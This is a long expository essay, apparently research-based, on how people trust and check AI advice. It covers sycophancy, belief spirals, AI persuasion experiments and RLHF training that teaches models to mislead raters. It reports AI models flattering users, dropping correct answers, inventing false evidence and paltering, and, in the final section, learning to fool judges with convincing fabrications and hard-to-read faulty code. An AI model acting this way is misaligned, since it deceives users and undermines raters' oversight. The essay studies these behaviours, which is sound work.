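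About 96% of the models' first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that dropped one had nearly always abandoned a correct answer. Across all the questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and DeepSeek 7B, a small older model, did so in 40%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently firmer. Firmness is not always good, since a model that never changes its answer will also keep its mistakes.

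The models were much more consistent in being polite. They praised the user, apologised or otherwise expressed agreement in 85% of replies. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model then repeated its original claim. A user who reads "you're absolutely right" may think he has corrected the model when it has changed nothing. He may also think his objection was a good one, even though the model would have replied the same way to a bad one.

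A user can learn more by objecting to an answer he knows to be right. If the model changes its answer, its agreement with him on other questions is weak evidence that he is right. He can also ask the same question in two new conversations, favoring a different answer in each, and see whether the model's answer shifts to match.

The Bayesian listener from the earlier example is very vulnerable to a sycophant, because he assumes that every adviser is either an expert or a guesser. Suppose a sycophant agrees with five unrelated things he already thinks 90% likely. His trust that it is an expert rises from 90% to over 99%, whereas his trust in the expert who told him two surprising truths fell to 3%. If the sycophant then affirms something he thinks is 2% likely, his belief in it rises to 61%, compared with 25% if the sycophant had not agreed with him first.

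### Belief spirals

Agreement does more harm when it is repeated about the same belief. Suppose a user is 60% sure that his employer is underpaying him, and thinks of a chatbot as an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time. He raises the subject three times, and it agrees each time. If he counts each agreement as new evidence, his confidence rises from 60% to 86%, then 96%, then 99%. If the chatbot was only repeating his suspicion, he has learned nothing about his pay. As he grows more certain, he may also put his case more strongly, and so get stronger agreement.

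A user who allows for sycophancy can escape this particular spiral. If he thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot would agree with him whether or not he is right, its first agreement should raise his confidence only to 69%. After ten agreements in a row, his confidence should fall back to 62%. Even if he were right, an honest adviser that is wrong a fifth of the time would agree with him ten times in a row only about one time in nine, so the long run of agreement is mostly evidence that the chatbot is flattering him.

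The same kind of double counting occurs when people talk to one another. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents who wanted only to be accurate. The agents received evidence about a single claim and told their neighbours their conclusions. Each agent treated every report as independent, even though a neighbour might have been repeating that agent's own view.

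Hahn and colleagues called a group polarised if it ended with at least one agent more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another equally sure that it was false. Agents who worked alone and never adjusted their trust did not polarise. Adjusting trust according to expectations caused some polarisation, and so did communication. Together they could cause more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects, especially in larger groups. Von Sydow and colleagues explain that these agents can come to regard a source as reliably wrong, so that each correct report from it makes them more certain of their mistaken belief.

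A chatbot user has fewer neighbours to disagree with him than these agents had, and a sycophantic chatbot may never disagree at all. But he also has other sources of information, such as friends, newspapers and payslips. The spiral is most dangerous for someone who has come to judge all these sources by whether they agree with him and the chatbot.

### The guru effect

A listener can notice that a claim conflicts with his beliefs only if he understands it well enough to see what it rules out. An obscure remark would normally count against the person who made it. But in what Dan Sperber calls the guru effect, a listener who regards the speaker's authority as beyond question concludes that the remark must be profound and that the fault is his, so he accepts it while only half understanding it.

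The listener will then look for a meaning that would make the remark worth believing. The meaning he settles on is likely to fit his other beliefs, because he chose it for that reason, so he finds nothing wrong when he checks it for coherence. His effort may also make the remark seem deeper. Other people see how seriously he takes it and become more willing to defer to the guru.

Accepting half-understood claims is often harmless. Most people who believe that E = mc² could not say what follows from it, and they are right to believe it. But they would have believed E = mc³ just as readily if their physics teacher had written it on the board. Their true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates are both close to 100%, so whether they end up with the right belief depends entirely on the teacher.

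Even scientists are in this position outside their own specialties. Chandra and colleagues collected problems that include one about the "diabolical point" of a fermion parity pump and another about the flow of a fluid over a flat plate. Specialists in either area would probably not know the terms used in the other. If an AI system gave a fluid dynamicist a wrong answer about the parity pump, nothing she believes would contradict it.

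Few people seem to regard AI as a guru yet. In July 2025, participants in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues rated both AI sources as fairly competent, but less so than the nurse. The AI nurse did better with people sceptical of conventional medicine. AI systems have since become much more capable. A longer record of being right would give people good reason to defer to them more, but it would also make people more willing to accept an answer that makes no sense to them.

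Unlike most gurus, an AI system will explain itself as often as the listener likes. But its explanations can replace an obscure statement with a pleasant one that he still doesn't understand. It is more useful for him to ask the system what he would expect to see if the claim were false. If the fluid dynamicist gets an answer that involves something she knows about, she can check it against what she already believes.

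## When people check AI advice and when they simply accept it

A question like this helps only a user who thinks to ask it. People become more vigilant when something seems odd, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, so it isn't obvious what would make a user check.

### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people use machine advice long before chatbots existed. They found that pilots, doctors and others who work with automated aids often fail to check a recommendation even when checking would be easy, a tendency called automation bias. A nurse might give the wrong dose because a computer recommended it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the computer gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their accuracy.

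Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for their finding that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Both findings can be true if people start out trusting algorithms on such tasks and lose that trust when they see one fail.

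Whether people accept AI advice also depends on the subject. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, again found that students preferred AI for factual questions and people for social ones, though they showed almost no general preference before considering the situation. People seem especially reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments with over 2,600 participants, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones.

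These findings are about which adviser people choose or say they trust, and they don't establish what people do once they see an AI's answer.

### Puzzles with a planted wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied when people check AI advice and when they accept it, in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Participants could ask ChatGPT for help in a chat window. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

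In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use the AI, and they opened the chat on slightly over half of the puzzles. They got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be right, 25 points better than people working alone, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, 14 points worse. The AI also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for those working alone, and confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

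The next table shows how often participants who opened the chat gave the AI's answer as their own. The last column divides the first rate by the second. This ratio is the multiplier from Bayes' rule, and it equals 1 when acceptance is no sign that an answer is right.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 1.2 |
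| Second experiment, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Third experiment, no reward | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.6 |

These results show very poor filtering, though they slightly overstate the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the planted answer by themselves. A fairer measure is how many right answers were lost. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong still got the puzzle right about 20% of the time, compared with about 46% for people working alone in the first experiment. Wrong advice therefore seems to have misled more than half of the people who would otherwise have been right. This estimate assumes that people who opened the chat were about as good at puzzles as those who didn't. In the second experiment, the two groups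 did equally well on a short intelligence test.

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles without making them use the AI more. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the limit, people who used the AI at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when the AI was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback, and also accepted slightly more of the right advice. If they had merely become warier, they would have rejected more of both, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. But they still did much worse when the AI was wrong, getting 46% of puzzles right compared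 with 64% unaided.

Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so it is hard to say which helped. A reward gives people a reason to think harder. Feedback also shows them that the AI is often wrong, which they could not easily discover in the other experiments.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who cannot tell whether advice is right can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them say that they didn't know. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

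In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" left their pay unchanged. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers now often do in search engines.

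| Experiment | Said "I don't know": without AI | With AI | Answered correctly: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The original and its repeat count as experiments 1a and 1b.) The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

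People who have just looked up an answer should be less inclined to say "I don't know", so the drop in those responses is not necessarily a mistake. The fall in correct answers is more worrying. If participants had asked the AI only about questions they couldn't answer, its errors would have replaced blanks and bad guesses, and the number of correct answers would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell by about two-thirds when no money was at stake. Many participants must have abandoned a correct answer or not tried to remember one.

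The chance to win or lose money helped somewhat. With money at stake, people asked the AI less often in the second and third experiments and gave more correct answers in all three, although the AI's answers were no better. So some of them had not been using all they knew without that incentive. Participants with AI in the second experiment would still have lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for those without it. Stakes of ten cents may be too small to make people try hard, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether larger sums would close the gap.

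These results seem inconsistent with the research on estimates, in which people moved only a third to a half of the way towards an adviser's answer. One likely reason is that participants in those studies had to give their own estimate first, so they had an answer to defend and could compromise between two numbers. A person who asks an AI about the turtle before thinking about it has no answer to defend, and couldn't compromise between green and brown as they could between two numbers.

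### Moral advice that seems good enough

Participants in the film experiments had no particular reason to think the AI was bad at film trivia. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people good reason to distrust an AI and then measured whether its advice still influenced them.

One study used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep your promise to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 after finding that you could get $300 online. In the first of its three experiments, 189 people read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. ChatGPT had written all of it, but half the participants believed that it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, yet his advice had no more effect on their answers. People's wariness of AI moral advisers may therefore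 affect how they rate the advisers more than whether they follow the advice.

In the second experiment, 490 people gave their own answer to a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI on other problems and then saw its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, its advice on the other problems was useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the quality of this version at -33 on a scale from -50 to 50, and the good version at 38. But both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, and it changed people's answers by about the same amount whichever version it came from. It also raised the useless version's rating from -33 to about zero.

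The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. Some participants read plausible reasons, while others read only a recommendation and a restatement of the facts. Both groups moved about eight points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between them. Another group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. This group moved seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and defer whenever the advice "seems good enough".

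That conclusion fits their results, but the third experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Even the recommendation without a reason mentioned both prices for the laptop, so readers could easily have worked out why to sell it for $300 instead of $200 and judged that reason for themselves. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat an unexplained recommendation to stop taking a medicine.

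The second experiment is harder to explain away. A track record may be a listener's best evidence about a much smarter adviser. These participants had formed a clear opinion of AdviceAI's record but didn't use it when they read the next answer. Algorithm aversion may work differently because the people who show it are deciding whether to consult an algorithm at all. Someone who has seen a chatbot fail may stop opening it, but may be no more careful when its answer appears at the top of a page of search results.

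### What fluency and warmth show

The easiest way for people to judge whether advice seems good enough is by how it sounds. Someone who can talk about a difficult subject clearly and without hesitating has usually thought about it before. Taking an interest in another person's problem also requires time and attention, so it is some evidence of goodwill.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that these signs lose their meaning when an AI system produces them. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, and it can be patient with millions of people at once. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the system really is fluent and helpful, but these traits don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person. Listeners have learned to discount a salesman's praise because they know that praise takes little effort and that he wants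 to sell something, whereas a chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, and the chatbot has no obvious motive. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) similarly suggests that the authoritative style of false AI answers may invite trust or shallow processing.

The effect of fluency is hard to eliminate. Maynard cites Fazio and colleagues (2015), who found that statements that are easier to process seem truer even to people who know they are false, and Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), who found that warnings do not remove the effect.

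In an experiment at Penn State University, reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information in a more or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to participants having a weaker sense that they were dealing with a machine, which people tend to think of as incapable of subjective judgement.

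This experiment gave every participant false information, so it measured only how often people accepted false claims. A conversational style may make people believe true claims more readily too. If so, making a chatbot friendlier would shift its users' criterion, so that they accept more of everything it says, without changing how well they tell true from false. The more often the chatbot was wrong, the more harm this would do.

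Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice its mistakes and are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. Shaw and Nave's results suggest the opposite. Across their experiments, people who scored higher on the intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less affected by whether the AI was right or wrong, while people who trusted AI more were affected more. But Maynard's worry is partly about influences that build up over months of working closely with an AI, and a session of seven puzzles can't rule those out.

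### How often models guess

Human experts often say when a question is outside their field. Maynard thinks language models have no built-in equivalent, but recent models differ too much in this respect for that generalisation to still hold.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess by asking them difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

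The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both its hallucination rate and how many of the questions it can answer correctly. For comparison, the last column of this table assumes that each model can answer 60% of the questions correctly and, on each of the rest, either gives a wrong answer or declines to answer.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
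|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

A model that guesses 92% of the time answers almost every question, so getting an answer from it is almost no evidence that the answer is correct. If a model guesses only 4% of the time, a definite answer is good evidence, much as it would be from a careful human expert. By making a model guess less often, a developer can restore some of the information about reliability that fluency no longer provides. Users still have to know which kind of model they are using, because all four write equally confident sentences when they answer. A low rate also shows only that a model declines to guess on this test, and would not protect users from an adviser that deliberately gave wrong answers.

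Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing on how developers and researchers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and take nothing away for a wrong one, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Participants in the film experiments who had no money at stake had the same incentive, since they lost no more by answering wrongly than by saying "I don't know". When such a participant consults a model trained under this kind of grading, little has encouraged either of them to admit ignorance.

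### Whether accepting the advice was a mistake

Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, and Shaw and Nave say that what they call cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had probably found ChatGPT reliable before, and the hidden instructions made it wrong about half the time. People who accepted an AI's answers in these experiments had therefore not necessarily stopped thinking.

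Although the AI in the first experiment was wrong half the time, it helped on average. Participants who used it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. They gained 25 points when it was right and lost 14 when it was wrong, so any AI that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their average. If it had been right 95% of the time and they had used it in the same way, they would have averaged 69%, and nearly all of their remaining errors would have come from using the AI too little.

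The planted errors were also unusual. Shaw and Nave picked the wrong answers that people find most tempting. Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions their model would get wrong, and three stronger models often got most of them right. Marcoccia and colleagues chose this design so that nobody could attribute the participants' deference to the AI's real reliability. But the participants didn't know the AI was unreliable, and it can be reasonable to follow a source you wrongly believe is reliable. As they acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

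This objection accounts for much of the high rate of acceptance and the rise in confidence, but not for everything. Landes and colleagues' participants had seen AdviceAI recommend potted plants and had rated it as bad, so they cannot have followed it because they thought it reliable. The objection also doesn't explain the effect of a conversational style, since a friendly tone is no evidence that ginger cures cancer. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who followed wrong advice learned straight away that their answer was wrong, yet they still followed more than half of the wrong advice overall. Some of this happened before they had seen the AI fail, but the rate is high for people who were paid to be right and could do well on their own.

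The experiments may overstate how well checking would catch a much smarter adviser's mistakes. Most people can see why the ball costs five cents once they think about it, so a participant who checked the AI's answer had a good chance of finding the error. When an AI makes a mistake in a field its user doesn't understand, the user could check the answer and still find nothing wrong.

### What gets people to check

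Warnings alone seem to do little. Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon with a warning that the information might be incorrect, and it did not make them more sceptical. Others got a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click to continue and others could skip. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, and trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked. Those who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so clicking may explain only part of the drop in their trust.

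Most chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is the same for true and false answers, so at best it makes users a little warier of both. A check that gives different results for true and false answers can help users tell them apart, as the feedback seems to have done in the puzzle experiment.

The experiments with money and the older research on accountability suggest that people also check more when something depends on the answer. This is reassuring for a single large decision, such as whether to have an operation, but less so for small ones. A user may ask a chatbot thousands of minor questions about food, money and the news, none of which seems worth checking, and the answers may gradually shape what he finds plausible when a large decision comes. Practice matters too, since participants in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025)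 were 15% worse at spotting fake news unaided after a month of discussing it with an AI.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) have studied interfaces that do this, and Maynard suggests testing whether they help users stay vigilant. A user can do the same without special software by writing down his own answer first. If the AI disagrees, he knows there is something to check. But if he doesn't know enough to write an answer, he will have nothing to compare with the AI's.

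## Judging arguments made by a stronger arguer

A user who has no answer of his own can still ask the AI for its reasons and judge those. This could be a good defence against a smarter adviser, because following an argument is usually much easier than inventing it.

### Finding an answer and recognising one

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and decide whether others' arguments should persuade them, and only secondarily to help them reach better conclusions alone. Their argumentative theory would explain why people easily find reasons for what they already believe but seldom criticise those reasons. A speaker who wants to win needs reasons for her own side and can leave it to her listeners to look for flaws. If the theory is right, people should judge other people's arguments better than their own.

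The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose E and 4, but the right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but about 70% do when they can exchange reasons in a group. At the 10% rate, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including someone who can solve it alone, so some groups must work out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

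Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member. They gave people an argument against the answer those people had just reached on a problem of this type. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, hardly anyone switched from right to wrong, and the least confident were no more likely to switch than the most confident. In group discussions, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. These listeners filtered arguments well, accepting many good ones and almost no bad ones.

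They could do so because they had everything they needed to check the argument. Once someone asks what a vowel behind the 7 would mean, the others can see the point. Discussion also helps with lie detection, medical diagnosis and economic forecasting, according to *Thinking together*, but nobody can tell that a forecast is right just by hearing the reasons for it. The gains vary even in pure logic. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found that groups were only modestly better than individuals at judging syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

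The people in Trouche's experiments had also committed to an answer before they read the argument. In the puzzles where ChatGPT gave planted wrong answers, the correct solutions were just as easy to recognise, yet most people who asked for its help accepted the wrong answers. They may have had no answer of their own to defend, and so no reason to look for a flaw.

An argument can fail because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises or because a premise is false. Thinking harder may reveal the first fault, but it can reveal a false premise only if the listener already knows the relevant fact. A better-informed adviser can always choose premises that the listener doesn't know enough to reject.

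### Mass persuasion and conversation

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. According to Maynard's summary of the evidence, most historical campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have failed because people doubt claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. But these campaigns mostly sent everyone the same message and couldn't respond to each person's objections. If a voter thinks a tax cut won't help her, an AI system can ask why and answer her specific objection.

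Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo try to change each person's mind over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had usually achieved little, especially with committed believers.

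In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why this worked by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI remained effective when the researchers told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of its replies. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons also worked. The AI became much less effective only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

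This fits Mercier's view that people respond to reasons. It also counts against Maynard's suggestion that AI gets past people's defences partly because they don't recognise that it is trying to persuade them. The participants who had been told did recognise that it was trying to persuade them, and they still changed their minds.

### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had one.

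Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, more than models told to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The number of checkable claims a model made strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

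Giving the models information about a participant, such as their existing views, age and party, added 0.4 points, much less than having plenty to say did. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. The two results seem to conflict, but Salvi's comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so GPT-4 may simply have argued better. The ability to predict a listener could still become a serious advantage for AI systems.

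About four-fifths of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

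| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims in the most persuasive kind of conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. The inaccuracy does not seem to have aided persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. It is mildly reassuring that lying gave the persuader no advantage, though it doesn't seem to have made the persuader much less convincing either.

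Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such conversations outside a paid experiment. Mercier could add that getting people's attention is a large part of persuasion, and that the experiments didn't test it. This is a fair point about political campaigns, but chatbot users start the conversation themselves.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so those experiments can't establish whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI that argued against a theory was nearly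 always arguing for the truth.

| Model | Moved people away from the theory | Moved people towards it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the columns is small enough to be due to chance. The first experiment was also large enough that a truth advantage of more than about one point is unlikely. Among the newer models, arguing for the truth worked better than arguing against it with Gemini, but worse with Claude and Grok. The researchers had given these three models permission to invent evidence, and a fact-check rated 41% to 89% of the claims they made in support of the theories as false.

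When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 instead argued against it in most conversations and refused in others, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate had a similar but weaker effect, making it 2.4 times as persuasive when it argued against the theories as when it argued for them. In both cases, the true side was more persuasive because the model held back from promoting the theories, not because listeners had become better at judging arguments.

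Participants did distinguish somewhat between true and false arguments. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A false case may persuade people that there is something in a theory, but less often change their minds completely. However, their ratings were a poor guide to which side was right. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, while across all four experiments they rated the AI slightly better when it argued against conspiracies.

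Checking each claim would not have fully protected participants. Most of what GPT-4o said in support of the theories was true, even when it had no instruction to be accurate. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, people still moved 11.5 points towards it in the quarter of conversations that scored highest for accuracy. The model could mislead by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. A rational listener who knew an adviser was biased would allow for its selection of evidence, but these participants did not know that the AI had instructions to mislead them.

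Some participants had heard the AI argue for a theory. The researchers later told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell below where it had started. The harm was therefore reversible, but people had moved a long way in both directions within about an hour, each time towards the view of the AI they had just heard. The correction also came with an announcement that the first AI had been lying, which someone misled by a chatbot at home would not get.

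Another experiment seems at first to show a large truth advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer. People chose the answer Claude recommended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. But people working alone already got 70% of the questions right, so they would often have agreed with a truthful persuader and disagreed with a deceptive one in any case. The change from 70% is a better measure of persuasion:

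| Persuader | Right answers when it was truthful | Right answers when it was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82% | 55% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |

Claude's truthful arguments roughly doubled the odds of a right answer, and its deceptive ones roughly halved them. The human persuaders' truthful and deceptive arguments also had about equal effects in opposite directions, but weaker than Claude's. People's existing knowledge was their main protection, and their ability to judge arguments added very little.

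Participants used what they knew to judge the persuader. When someone stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often from then on. Claude also became less persuasive over the ten questions when it argued for wrong answers, but not noticeably when it argued for right ones.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed most of this protection by choosing questions that students found hard. Each question had two possible answers, and students working alone were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In four experiments, the researchers found little sign that AI assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Arguing for the truth gave the assistants an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own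 answer.

In one study, participants discussed each question for up to five minutes with an assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the good assistant far more, and it persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the bad one. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Participants did not recognize from the bad assistant's arguments alone that it was always wrong.

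### Training on approval

The models in these experiments were mostly following instructions to persuade. Training can also make a model persuasive without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more common. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training rewards those too.

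Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain obvious mistakes, and 20% contain subtle ones. Raters approve 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with obvious mistakes, and 70% of those with subtle mistakes. Each round of training weights each kind of answer by how often raters approve it.

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
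| After one round | 77% | 63% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 69% |

Training a model on raters' approval improves it, but its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. It will keep improving only if raters approve right answers more often than even its most convincing mistakes. If it learns to make mistakes that they approve 95% of the time, and they approve right answers less often than that, further training will eventually make it less accurate. This becomes more likely as the questions get harder for the raters, since a correct answer may look strange to them while a wrong one can look exactly as they expect.

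Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, people approved the models' work more often, though its quality had hardly improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 47% to 70% in the other. In the programming task, the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were hard to read but passed the judges' own tests.

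These results, now a standard illustration of the problem, are weaker than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The automated judge that stood in for human raters during training had not seen the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. When they gave a newer model and its judge the full stories, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured it.

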